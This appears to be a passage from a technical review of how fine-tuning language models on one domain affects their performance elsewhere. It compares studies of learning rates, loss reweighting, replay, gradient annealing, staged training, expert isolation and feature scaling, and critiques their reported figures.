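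The forecasts can still help decide which subjects need more test questions or replay data. The researchers added 220 examples from engineering and law to the tuning set, using the untuned Qwen's outputs as the answers. More engineering data raised the engineering score substantially, while more law data made little difference to the law score. When the two subjects were mixed in proportion to the forecasts for each, Qwen kept most of its gain on Math-LightEval, at 80.1%.

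### Training on someone else's data

Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, asked how much worse a model does when its training and test data come from different sources. The task was to tell from a recording whether a crying baby is in pain or discomfort. Wu froze four pre-trained audio networks and trained a small classifier on the output of each. A fifth classifier used hand-designed acoustic features. Three public collections of recordings were large enough for the comparison, giving six ordered pairs of training and test collections for each classifier, or 30 combinations in all.

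In 18 of the 30 pairs, the classifier trained on another collection did significantly worse than one trained on the test collection's own data, after correcting for the 30 tests. Most of the other 12 pairs used DAC, a set of low-quality recordings from volunteers, as the test collection. The next table gives macro-F1 scores for DAC and a second collection, CryClass. Macro-F1 averages over the two classes and runs from 0 to 1.

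| Features | DAC → DAC | CryClass → DAC | CryClass → CryClass | DAC → CryClass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 0.422 | 0.695 | 0.730 | 0.561 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.571 | 0.786 | 0.736 | 0.590 |
| CLAP | 0.508 | 0.749 | 0.829 | 0.597 |
| AST | 0.521 | 0.623 | 0.798 | 0.637 |
| Hand-designed | 0.435 | 0.455 | 0.816 | 0.555 |

Training on DAC instead of CryClass lowered the CryClass score by 0.15 to 0.26. Training on CryClass gave higher scores on DAC's test set than training on DAC did, with all five sets of features, though none of the five gains is significant by itself because DAC has only 78 test recordings. CryClass has 541 training recordings and DAC has 315, but when Wu cut CryClass to 315 and repeated the test with three of the networks, training on CryClass still gave higher scores on average. DAC's training data may be too noisy to teach a classifier much.

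Wu calls the 18 losses negative transfer, but they would not count as such under the formula of Wang, Dai and colleagues, because in these pairs the source data replace the target data instead of adding to them. In a separate experiment, two of the networks were trained on source and target data together, and the results were better than with target data alone in all four cases. With CLAP, a classifier scored 0.597 on CryClass when trained only on DAC, 0.829 when trained only on CryClass, and 0.911 when trained on both.

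The gain from adding data depended on the labels. Each collection has its own list of reasons for crying, which Wu first translated into a common list. When Wu pooled the original labels instead, the CLAP score on DAC fell to 0.435, below the 0.508 from DAC data alone. Wu also found 349 groups of identical recordings that had different labels in different collections, and 292 of these disagreements were about whether the baby was hungry. No single classifier can match both labels, so these conflicts are an example of the λ term of Ben-David and colleagues. Wu removed the duplicates before training. With wav2vec 2.0, training on CryClass alone scored higher on DAC than joint training with translated labels (0.786 against 0.706), although the paper describes joint training as the best option in all four cases.

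### The form of the question

Two domains can differ in subject or in the form of their questions, and several results suggest that form matters at least as much. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) tuned two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, to choose an answer from a list of options, as software does when it routes a support ticket. They compared each tuned model with its untuned version, using one random seed.

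The first training set had 95,461 examples. In about half of them, the model had to match a request to an intent such as "cancel order", and the rest were commonsense questions. A second, mixed set had only 12,000 examples but included several kinds of reasoning questions, as well as long documents. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Banking77 consists of customer messages to a bank, each labeled with one of 77 intents, and JevBench is a set of 231 varied decisions. The other six tests cover knowledge and reasoning.

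| Test | 4B, intent set | 4B, mixed set | 0.6B, intent set | 0.6B, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | +7.7 | +6.2 | +41.8 | +38.3 |
| BoolQ | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| WinoGrande | +0.8 | +4.0 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| SciQ | +0.3 | +0.3 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.2 | −1.3 | +3.0 | +6.2 |
| MMLU | −4.0 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | −3.9 | −1.2 | −4.4 | −1.8 |
| JevBench | −6.5 | −1.3 | −3.0 | +1.3 |

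The large gains are all on Banking77. No Banking77 message was in the training data, but both training sets contained the same kind of question. Li and Wagle conclude that gains are limited to the kinds of task seen in training, and that knowledge tests such as MMLU remain "virtually flat". This fairly describes the results for the mixed set, but the 4B model lost about four points on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro after training on the intent set.

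The errors on JevBench suggest that the losses came from what the training set left out. The right answer is "yes" for 35 of the benchmark's 74 yes/no questions. The untuned 4B model answered "yes" 36 times, and after training on the intent set it did so 49 times. The intent set had no yes/no questions, and "none of these" was the right answer in only 250 of its examples. The tuned model also chose "none of these" less often and followed misleading keywords more often. The mixed set recovered much of the loss with an eighth as many examples.

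The 4B model can also read images, and training it on text alone raised its accuracy on MMBench, a test of questions about pictures, from 82.4% to between 84.1% and 85.3%. MMBench repeats each question with the options in different orders and gives credit only if every answer is right. The untuned model had already answered most of the newly credited questions correctly in some orders. Li and Wagle had shuffled the options during training, so the model probably learned to pay less attention to their order, and this carried over to questions about pictures.

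The adapters in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* allow a cleaner test, because the questions have the same form in every domain and differ only in content. The model answers a question, a user withdraws part of the evidence, and the model answers again. The right answer changes only in some cases, because the remaining evidence may still support the original one. The four domains are choosing a candidate by priority or score (SimplePriority), tracking where a person is (bAbI), and two collections of logic problems (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter for each domain on each of five models.

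On cases where the answer should stay the same, an adapter raised accuracy within its own domain by 32 to 53 points on average, depending on the domain. Transfer to other domains was much weaker. The table shows how the SimplePriority adapter changed accuracy in the other three domains, in percentage points relative to the untuned model. Each figure is the average of the cases where the answer should stay the same and those where it should change.

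| Model | FOLIO | ProofWriter | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.4 | +2.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.9 | +1.5 | +6.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +5.5 | +3.0 | +20.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +5.4 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.4 | +2.2 | +1.5 |

Twelve of the 15 changes are gains, though most are small. The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. On FOLIO, Gemma-3-4B gained 23.4 points on cases where the answer should stay the same and lost 12.4 on cases where it should change. When the answer should change in FOLIO, it always changes to "Unknown", so the adapter may have made the model less likely to answer "Unknown" in general, which would help on the first kind of case and hurt on the second.

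Adapters trained on other domains could do far more harm. On FOLIO cases where the answer should change, the ProofWriter adapter cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 91.0% to 52.0%, although both domains consist of logic problems with the same three possible answers.

### The same data, opposite signs

Tuning on the same data can produce positive transfer in one model and negative transfer in another. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tuned three small models on healthcare, legal and finance data, with three random seeds for each combination. One test was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions tend to draw fluent but false answers from language models. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model puts more probability on the true answers. The table gives the average change in this score from the untuned model.

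| Model | Untuned score | Healthcare | Legal | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | −0.007 | −0.004 | −0.020 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | −0.069 | −0.008 | −0.056 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | −0.026 | +0.022 | +0.021 |

Gemma's score fell 13% after healthcare tuning and 11% after finance tuning. Llama's fell slightly after healthcare tuning but rose after finance and legal tuning. Llama's gains are probably real, because they are two to three times the standard deviation between seeds and were almost the same size when Paramkusham trained on a deliberately corrupted version of the data. Legal tuning changed truthfulness by an average of only +0.003 across the three models, so the average alone would wrongly suggest that it has no effect.

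The reason the models differ is unclear. Gemma had the best score before tuning and lost the most, as the variance argument predicts for a domain where the general model is already good. But Llama, which had the second-best score before tuning, gained more than TinyLlama, which had the worst, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Paramkusham also sent each model 200 harmful requests and counted the answers that were not refusals. TinyLlama refused nothing even before tuning. For Gemma and Llama, the share of requests they did not refuse rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 3.3 points on average. An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama failed to refuse 70% of the requests after legal tuning. That figure was too high because the scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" and missed those typed with a curly apostrophe. The corrected figure is 10.2%, compared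 with 8.5% for the untuned model. The current version still gives the old figure in a duplicate conclusion at the end.

### How often do most domains lose?

The next table counts the losses in each study. It covers the six knowledge and reasoning tests on both models for Li and Wagle, and the truthfulness scores above for Paramkusham.

| Study | Training data | Baseline | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
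| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics | Untuned model | 35 of 39 |
| Paramkusham | Healthcare, legal, finance | Untuned model | 7 of 9 |
| Wu | Another collection of recordings | Classifier trained on the test collection | 18 of 30 (significant only) |
| Li and Wagle | Intent set | Untuned model | 7 of 12 |
| Li and Wagle | Mixed set | Untuned model | 3 of 12 |
| *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* | SimplePriority | Untuned model | 3 of 15 |

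In four of the six rows, most results are losses. A drop of 0.05 points counts the same as a drop of 12, and the rows differ too much for their counts to be combined. In the two rows with few losses, the training data resembled the test questions in form. The mixed set contained several kinds of multiple-choice question, and the retraction tasks all follow the same script. The mathematics solutions in LIMO look nothing like a multiple-choice exam. Similarity in form may explain part of the difference in losses, but the studies also differ in models, amounts of data and training settings, and the learning rate alone can change how much a model loses.

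Few of these experiments include enough repeated runs to distinguish a small loss from chance. Li and Wagle used one seed, and Zhang and colleagues give no spread for the changes by subject. Even three seeds may not be enough. In one of Paramkusham's experiments, which mixed general safety examples into Gemma's finance data, Gemma failed to refuse 2% of harmful requests with one seed, 15% with another and 69.5% with the third.

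The baselines differ too. Wu's experiment counts a classifier as a loss if it does worse than one trained on the right data, a higher bar than beating an untuned model. If the other studies had compared their off-domain scores with a single-domain expert's, they would probably have reported far more losses. The retraction study allows this comparison for one model, Gemma-3-4B. It gained 20.5 points on bAbI from the SimplePriority adapter, but the bAbI adapter brought it to nearly 100%, about 38 points higher.

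Benchmarks also represent domains only loosely. The law questions in MMLU-Pro are exam questions, so Qwen's loss of 0.19 points on them is weak evidence of how it would handle a company's contracts. Synthetic data has the same problem. In *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations*, Yun, Uyehara and colleagues (2026) built a simulated and a real version of one domain. The task is to write the settings for a simulation of a cowpea plot from an overhead image, including the number of plants, their positions and the chlorophyll in their leaves. The simulated version has 2,800 images with exactly known settings. For the real version, the researchers measured chlorophyll in only 24 of 180 plots. Simulated images are therefore the obvious training data, but a gain on them need not carry over to real photographs.

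In that study, models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, given only instructions and examples in the prompt, often made larger errors than the dataset baselines. When an untuned model is that weak, tuning could clearly improve it and still leave it too inaccurate to use.

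## Experiments that change how the model is trained

Some of the harm from fine-tuning comes from the training recipe rather than the data. Researchers can measure how much by changing the recipe while keeping the data fixed. The easiest thing to change is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

### A smaller learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that many reports of severe damage come from training at learning rates of 5×10⁻⁶ or 2×10⁻⁵. They tuned small open models at several rates on two datasets that untuned models handle badly. MedCalc has about 10,000 patient notes, each paired with a question that needs a clinical calculation and with a worked solution. ESCI has 49,000 pairs of a shopping query and a product, and the model must label each product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement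 or irrelevant. They measured the damage by averaging scores on instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval), leaving out any test on which a model had scored below 50% before tuning.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after tuning on MedCalc, at the higher and the lower rate.

| Model | MedCalc, 5×10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, 1×10⁻⁶ | General, 5×10⁻⁶ | General, 1×10⁻⁶ |
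|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.8 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.1 | 55.9 | 26.6 | 67.3 |
| Average | 55.8 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 69.2 |

Cutting the rate to a fifth lowered the MedCalc score by 2.4 points but reduced the drop on the general tests by 31 points. Qwen2.5-3B lost five points on MedCalc, while Gemma lost none.

The higher rate did much less damage on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because picking an option is easier than writing out a long solution or a program. A team that checks its tuned model only on multiple-choice questions could therefore miss most of the harm.

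A learning rate can be too low. When Lin and colleagues tuned a coding model on 395,000 mathematics problems, 5×10⁻⁶ worked best, and at 5×10⁻⁷ the model learned too little mathematics. Training also takes longer at a lower rate. At 1×10⁻⁶, Gemma reached its best MedCalc score only around the twelfth pass through the data. Sood and colleagues trained their meeting-minutes adapters for only 15 to 35 updates, so the adapters would probably have done even worse at a lower rate. Lin and colleagues have no rule for choosing the rate in advance, so a team has to try several.

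### Why smaller steps might help

Their explanation treats a language model as a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it uses to encode that text, so damage to general ability appears as longer codes for general text. If each training step moves the model's predictions a fraction λ of the way towards the domain data, the code length for general text grows per step by at most the sum of a term proportional to λ and a term proportional to λ².

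Now fix the domain gain, Δ, that the training has to achieve. With steps half as long, the model needs about twice as many. The parts proportional to λ add up to the same total as before, but the parts proportional to λ² add up to half as much. This gives the bound

added code length on general text ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A smaller λ shrinks only the last term. The first remains however small the steps are, and it grows with the domain gain, so the theory never promises that tuning is harmless. It also limits only the worst case, and its steps are an idealised stand-in for real gradient descent.

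Both constants depend mainly on hard tokens, the words or word pieces in the training answers that the model gave a low probability. For a given tolerance for general damage, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of hard tokens per example, so an answer with a quarter as many hard tokens allows steps twice as long. This fits the ESCI results, where the higher learning rate did about as well as the lower one when the training answers contained only the label, but the lower rate was better when they also contained reasoning.

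### Giving hard tokens less weight

If hard tokens do most of the damage, a trainer can reduce their influence. The method that Lin and colleagues propose, TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting), multiplies the loss on each token by

w = p^(1/τ)

where p is the model's current probability for the correct token and τ controls how steeply the weight falls. The formula is the solution to a small optimisation problem, which puts the weight on low-loss tokens but includes a penalty for concentrating it on too few of them. With τ = 0.5, a token with p = 0.9 keeps 81% of its loss and a token with p = 0.1 keeps 1%. Before weighting, the hard token's loss is 22 times the easy one's, and afterwards it is about a quarter of it. TALR recalculates the weights at every step, never lets one fall below 0.01, and sets τ to the median loss in the current batch.

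The drawback is that hard tokens often carry the knowledge the model is supposed to learn. In one MedCalc solution, the improbable token was the number in a conversion factor between opioid doses. Lin and colleagues respond that hard tokens become easier during training and then regain their weight. But the method is sensitive to τ. With τ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B reached only 21.7% on MedCalc, compared with 58.3% with the median rule. They say the fixed value gives hard tokens too little weight, but the median rule gives them even less whenever the median loss is below 1, so this explanation is incomplete.

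They compared TALR with four older remedies and averaged the results over the three models in the previous table. The L2 penalty grows as the model's weights move away from their starting values. Model averaging blends the tuned and untuned weights, as in WiSE-FT. FLOW fixes a weight for each training example before training, with lower weights for harder examples.

| Method | MedCalc, 1×10⁻⁶ | General, 1×10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, 5×10⁻⁶ | General, 5×10⁻⁶ |
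|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Model averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

At the higher learning rate, TALR scored 12 points higher than plain fine-tuning on the general tests and 1.7 points lower on MedCalc, the best tradeoff among the methods that still learned the task well. But plain fine-tuning at the lower rate scored 19 points higher on the general tests than TALR at the higher rate, and only 0.8 points lower on MedCalc. At the lower rate, TALR scored 2.5 points higher than plain fine-tuning on the general tests but 3.3 points lower on MedCalc, which is hardly an improvement.

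Model averaging did much worse here than in the image experiments of Wortsman and colleagues because the untuned models are very poor at MedCalc. Their error b² is large, so the formula for the best blend gives the tuned model a weight close to 1. A blend that gives the untuned model a substantial share loses most of the improvement from tuning.

LoRA's figures are the least reliable. Lin and colleagues trained it at the same learning rates as the full model, although adapters usually need far higher ones, so it barely learned the task. LoRA's low general average comes from Gemma alone, which scored 12.41% at both rates even though its MedCalc scores differed, so that looks like a failed evaluation. Without Gemma, LoRA's general average is 67.4% at the lower rate and 66.2% at the higher one.

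Lin and colleagues conclude that no method removes the trade-off between domain gain and general loss. They compared the methods only on MedCalc because they lost access to their computers, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models (described below). Their tables omit the untuned models, so they don't show how much damage remains at the lower rate.

### Mixing in general data

The usual alternative is replay, which here means mixing general examples into the training data. The proportion is hard to choose because the best ratio for one domain is often wrong for the next, and testing each ratio takes a separate training run.

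In *Finetune Once*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this compute on three open models and four domains: finance, medicine, law and recent news. They tried one, three and five parts of general data for each part of domain data. Together, the three runs process 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 times as much data as one run on the domain data alone. The measured GPU time has a similar ratio, averaging 75.9 GPU-hours per domain for the three runs and 6.7 for the single run.

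Their alternative, Dynamic Boosted Annealing, uses the general data only once. It runs 121,519 general examples through the model with a learning rate of zero, so the weights stay fixed while the optimiser keeps a running average of the gradients. This average gives the direction that would improve the model on general data. The team stores a compressed version and reuses it for every domain.

Domain training then adds a small share of the stored gradient to each domain gradient. The share starts at 200/T, where T is the number of steps (2% for a run of 10,000 steps), and falls to zero by the end. The method also compares the directions of the two gradients and takes longer steps when they are dissimilar, on the reasoning that an unfamiliar domain needs more learning. The learning rate starts at 10⁻⁷ and declines to zero over a single pass through the data.

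The table averages the published scores over all 12 combinations of model and domain. Tang and colleagues normalised the general scores, so they are not accuracies, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | Domain score | General score | GPU-hours per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain data only | 77.8 | 54.0 | 6.7 |
| Mixed with general data | 75.3 | 64.9 | 75.9 |
| LoRA | 72.2 | 68.5 | 4.9 |
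| Dynamic Boosted Annealing | 76.6 | 70.1 | 6.8 |

Mixing in general data recovered 11 points of general score but lowered the domain score by 2.5 points. Mixing can probably protect general ability more than this, since Tang and colleagues reported the ratio with the best domain score, not the best balance between the two scores. The annealing method did better on both scores with a tenth of the compute. That figure seems to leave out the initial pass over the general data, which is larger than the whole finance dataset, but the pass is needed only once per model.

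Much of annealing's advantage comes from the news domain, which consists of true/false questions about articles published after December 2024. On news, the general score was 22.2 with domain data only, 54.7 with mixing and 66.1 with annealing. In the other three domains, annealing led mixing by only about three points. Untuned Qwen3-8B scored 31% on the news test, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so tuning probably taught it, in part, how to answer in the required form.

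The low learning rate may account for some of the benefit. The adjustment for gradient similarity can lengthen a step by at most a factor of ten, so the effective rate never exceeds 10⁻⁶, the rate that worked well for Lin and colleagues. On the news questions, Tang and colleagues tested the low rate without the other two components, and it scored worse than the full method on both measures for all three models. But the full method's scores differ between that test and the main comparison. For Phi-4, the general score is 67.4 in one and 77.9 in the other, a gap as large as many of the effects under study.

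The stored gradient can protect only what is in the general data, which here is mostly Chinese and English question answering. It is also computed at the starting weights, where the slope is close to zero for any domain the model has already converged on. Damage to such a domain comes from curvature, which an average gradient does not measure.

### Training domains in stages

A team that must serve several new domains can also choose which ones to train together. In *Synergy over Discrepancy* (NeurIPS 2025), Ye, Chen and colleagues divide the domains into groups and train on one group after another.

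For each pair of domains, the team computes two numbers between 0 and 1. The discrepancy measures how differently the two domains use words. The synergy is the average of their vocabulary overlap and the similarity of their average text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Putting two domains in the same group adds λ × synergy − discrepancy to a total score, where λ is now a coefficient the team chooses. Training also incurs a penalty that grows with how far the model's weights move. The team searches for the grouping with the highest score.

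News summaries and question answering, for example, had a synergy of 0.88 and a discrepancy of 0.12. With λ = 0.5, the pair adds 0.32. News summaries and topic labelling had a synergy of 0.40 and a discrepancy of 0.60, which subtracts 0.40, so the method tends to separate them. During each stage, a cap limits how far the shared weights can move, and each domain has its own small adapter.

Their theory extends the distance bound of Ben-David and colleagues to several domains. The average error across domains is at most the sum of the average training error, a term for how far the weights can move, a penalty for the distances between domains, and a sampling error that shrinks with more data. Like the original, the bound limits error, not the change in error from the general model. Because it covers an average, one domain can get worse while the bound still holds.

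A second theorem bounds the error in the worst stage by 1 minus the grouping score, plus sampling error. This can't be true as stated. If two domains have identical text and random labels, their discrepancy is 0 and their synergy is 1. With λ = 1 and almost no movement of the weights, the score is then about 1, so the theorem implies almost no error on labels that nobody can predict. The score can't guarantee accuracy because it depends only on the texts and the weights.

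The method gave the best result in all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks, but beat the strongest alternative by only 0.2 to 0.9 points.

| Grouping | News summaries (ROUGE-L) | Question answering (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| All four tasks together | 41.2 | 63.1 |
| Two stages, random groups | 41.7 | 63.9 |
| Two stages, chosen groups | 42.2 | 64.8 |
| One task per stage | 42.0 | 64.2 |

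Training in two stages with random groups gave about half of the improvement, and choosing the groups gave the rest. When the team set λ to zero, to group domains only by the distance between them (discrepancy), the summary score was 40.8, lower than with random groups.

Ye and colleagues also report that high-synergy pairs gained the most, 1.8 points compared with 0.9 for the least compatible pair. The figures for the best pairs are hard to reconcile with the main results. The reported average for sentiment and question answering on Llama-2-13B is 91.2, which is higher than either separate score (90.2 and 67.2).

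Staging adds negligible computation, and peak memory was a third lower than in full fine-tuning. But a team needs text from every domain before starting, so a domain that arrives later requires a new plan. The tests cover only the domains in the training data, so they don't show how staging affects anything else.

### Separate experts inside one model

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Different domains tend to use different experts, so a trainer can try to keep the domains' updates apart while still producing a single model.

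In *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite in three phases on six domains: mathematics, code, parsing users' intentions, customer-service summaries, legal judgments and translation from Cherokee.

For the first 20% of training steps, the router and the shared layers learn from all domains, and the method counts how often each domain uses each expert. An expert belongs to a domain if the domain uses it at least 60% as often as the expert it uses most. From 20% to 70%, the shared layers are frozen, and each batch updates only the router and its own domain's experts. For the last 30%, the router is also frozen, and only the experts learn. If an expert belongs to two domains, each domain gets its own copy. A penalty that fades during training keeps the new router's choices close to the old router's.

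The next table compares this with full fine-tuning. The domain score is the average of results on eight tests in the six domains, and the general score is the average of results on seven other tests, such as MMLU and TriviaQA.

| Model | Domain average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| Full tuning, one model per domain | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| Full tuning, one model for all six | 46.6 | 55.5 |
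| LoRA, one model for all six | 43.9 | 56.7 |
| Expert isolation, one model for all six | 51.6 | 62.4 |

Full fine-tuning on a single domain lowered the general average from 62.4 to 58.8, and tuning one model on all six domains lowered it to 55.5. The joint model also scored 4.4 points lower in the domains than the single-domain models, a much clearer loss from joint training than the one at T-Tech. Expert isolation removed both losses on average and took 54 minutes of training, compared with 172 for full fine-tuning on the mixture.

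With full tuning, the general average fell from 61.7 to 55.5 as Li and colleagues increased the number of domains from two to six. With expert isolation, it stayed between 62 and 63 throughout. Most of the protection came from restricting updates to each domain's own experts. Without this restriction, the general average was 55.6, almost the same as with full tuning.

Some scores fell slightly, which the averages don't show. On MBPP, a test of programming, one of the six domains, the untuned model scored 44.6 and the final model 43.7. Scores on three of the seven general tests also fell, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The method doesn't rule out such losses, because the shared layers are unprotected for the first fifth of training.

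Every training example also needs a domain label. Li and colleagues expect problems when domains are similar, because the domains' experts would overlap. They tested one model and at most six domains of equal size, whereas T-Tech's platform serves more than 200 applications. The method has no equivalent for ordinary models, which have no experts to separate.

### Scaling features instead of adding them

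A trainer can restrict how an update changes an ordinary model. In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) freeze all the weights and learn one scaling factor for each hidden feature. A factor of 1.05 makes a feature 5% stronger wherever it occurs, and 0.95 makes it 5% weaker. All factors start at 1, and after training the team multiplies them into the weights, so the model runs no slower. LoRA, by contrast, adds a matrix BA, which can combine features in ways the original model never did.

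The basic method, GAIN, scales the output of each attention layer, using 46,080 factors in GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, also scales the hidden units of the feed-forward layers and uses 230,400 factors. The smallest possible LoRA adapter on the same attention outputs has 92,160 parameters.

Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on eight kinds of text in sequence, with 200,000 tokens of each. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. The table shows the percentage change in perplexity from the pre-trained model, both immediately after training on each domain and at the end of the sequence.

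| Domain, in training order | GAIN, right after | GAIN, at the end | LoRA, right after | LoRA, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | −2.9 | −2.2 | −9.8 | +22.6 |
| Wikipedia | −11.0 | −10.3 | −25.2 | +31.0 |
| Financial text | −5.6 | −4.6 | −13.4 | +37.4 |
| Novels | −24.0 | −23.5 | −25.5 | −4.5 |
| Medical exam questions | −8.0 | −7.5 | −23.9 | +15.0 |
| Narrative passages | −14.2 | −13.5 | −28.1 | +22.5 |
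| Film reviews | −11.9 | −11.7 | −24.2 | +1.6 |
| Everyday scenes | −8.5 | −8.5 | −20.8 | −20.8 |

Right after training, LoRA's improvement was on average about twice GAIN's, though the two were almost level on novels. Most of LoRA's improvement was later lost, and six of the eight domains ended up worse than before any tuning. GAIN kept nearly all of its improvement. GAIN-FFN closed most of the initial gap, with an average improvement of 17.9% right after training, compared with 21.4% for LoRA.

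Yao and colleagues describe this as an improvement in earlier domains, which it is relative to the pre-trained model. But in all seven earlier domains, GAIN did slightly worse than it had right after learning that domain. Most of the improvement is therefore what the model learned from each domain's own data and retained.

Replay narrows the gap between LoRA and GAIN-FFN. Yao and colleagues stored just 16 text sequences from each earlier domain and drew on them in every fourth step when training a larger LoRA adapter. On earlier domains, the adapter ended up 13.7% better than the pre-trained model, compared with 11.7% worse without replay. GAIN-FFN was 13.4% better with no stored data, which they count as a tie. LoRA with replay also improved more on new domains (22.4% against 17.3%), so it would be the better choice for a team that is allowed to keep a little old data. GAIN-FFN has the advantage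 where privacy rules or licences forbid storing old data.

The GAIN paper attributes GAIN's stability to a theorem that scaling a matrix never creates an output direction the original matrix could not produce. The theorem is correct but probably does not explain much. An attention output's weight matrix is square and normally has full rank, so its outputs can already point in any direction, and adding LoRA's update BA creates no new ones either. The theorem also still applied at a high learning rate of 10⁻², where GAIN-FFN left earlier domains 13.5% worse. A simpler explanation is that GAIN changes the model very little. At the standard rate, 98.7% of its scaling factors stayed within 5% of 1.

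Yao and colleagues trained GAIN-FFN separately on five domains and compared the factors. The updates were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between 0 and 0.14, but 20% to 40% of their variance was common to all five. Removing this shared component halved the benefit to other domains, and keeping only the shared component preserved 81% of it. The researchers suggest that pre-training leaves some features too strong or too weak for most text, and that training on almost any domain corrects this.

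If the domain updates share a component, part of any update could be safe to apply everywhere. The strength of the evidence depends on how the researchers define that component. If it is the average of the five updates, even five unrelated updates would appear to share about 20% of their variance, because each makes up a fifth of the average. The average would also include the update from the domain it is tested on, so a fairer test would leave that domain out of the average.

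GAIN-FFN did not protect every ability. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned five models on seven domains, then tested them on seven standard benchmarks. On Mistral-7B, LoRA lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 10.7 points, while GAIN-FFN raised it by 1.5. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, GAIN-FFN lowered the score in all five models, by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Scaling can't create features the model lacks. It still worked when the team adapted the English-trained GPT-2 to German, though its gain was three points smaller than LoRA's. They did not test languages or formats further from the original training data.

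### The methods compared

The five studies used different models, tests and baselines, so the next table shows each method's result beside a comparison from the same study. Higher scores are better. The last two rows give changes in perplexity instead of scores.

| Method | Domain gain | Effect elsewhere | Data needed beyond the domain's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 53.4, against 55.8 at five times the rate | 69.2, against 38.1 | None |
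| TALR at the higher rate | 54.2, against 55.8 for plain tuning | 50.2, against 38.1 | None |
| Mixing in general data | 75.3, against 77.8 for domain data only | 64.9, against 54.0 | General data in every run |
| Dynamic Boosted Annealing | 76.6, against 77.8 for domain data only | 70.1, against 54.0 | General data once per model |
| Training in stages | 0.2 to 0.9 points above the best alternative | Not measured | Text from all domains at the start |
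| Expert isolation | 51.6, against 46.6 for full tuning on the mixture | 62.4, against 55.5 (untuned: 62.4) | A domain label for every example |
| GAIN-FFN | −17.9%, against −21.4% for LoRA | −12.9%, against +17.9% | None |
| LoRA with replay | −22.4%, against −24.3% without | −13.7%, against +11.7% | 16 sequences per earlier domain |

In most rows, the method slightly reduces the domain gain and avoids much of the loss elsewhere. Expert isolation is the exception, because joint training had already made its comparison model worse in its own domains. The simplest changes, a lower learning rate and a small replay store, worked about as well as the elaborate ones, though no study tested them together.

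The entries under "effect elsewhere" are all averages, so none of them rules out degradation in an individual domain. Ye and colleagues tuned their caps on weight movement for the best scores, and the caps don't guarantee a limit on the damage to any domain.

How well LoRA ranks in these comparisons depends heavily on its learning rate. Lin and colleagues trained it at 10⁻⁶ and 5×10⁻⁶, and it hardly learned. Yao and colleagues mostly trained it at 10⁻³, and it forgot a lot. When they lowered the rate to 3×10⁻⁴, the damage to earlier domains fell from 17.9% to between 7% and 10%. Neither team used LoRA's best setting, so both probably overstate how much better the newer methods are.

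## Studies of what changes inside the model

Researchers found all the performance drops described so far from test scores. It would be more useful to know from the update itself which domains it will harm. Researchers can now measure which neurons an update changes, how much a domain uses those neurons, and how sensitive the domain's loss is to the change. With these measurements, they have explained several drops after they occurred and partly reversed them, but they have rarely predicted one.

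### Why nobody can read harm from an update

An update to a model with four billion weights consists of four billion changes, none labeled by the domain it affects. The larger problem is that the update alone doesn't determine the harm to tickets. By the second-order expansion in the theory above, that harm also depends on the slope and curvature of the ticket loss.

Suppose the ticket loss rises steeply when weight 1 changes and hardly at all when weight 2 changes, while the reverse is true of the contract loss. An update to weight 1 then raises the ticket loss much more than the contract loss. If the two domains swapped loss surfaces, the same update would mainly harm contracts instead.

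This report uses "update opacity" to mean that the change in the weights does not show, by itself, which domains will get worse. Finding out requires data from the domain at risk, and with enough of that data, researchers can test the tuned model directly. A measurement inside the model is worth making only if it comes before the tuning, needs less data than a test, or helps repair the damage.

### How maths got worse after question answering

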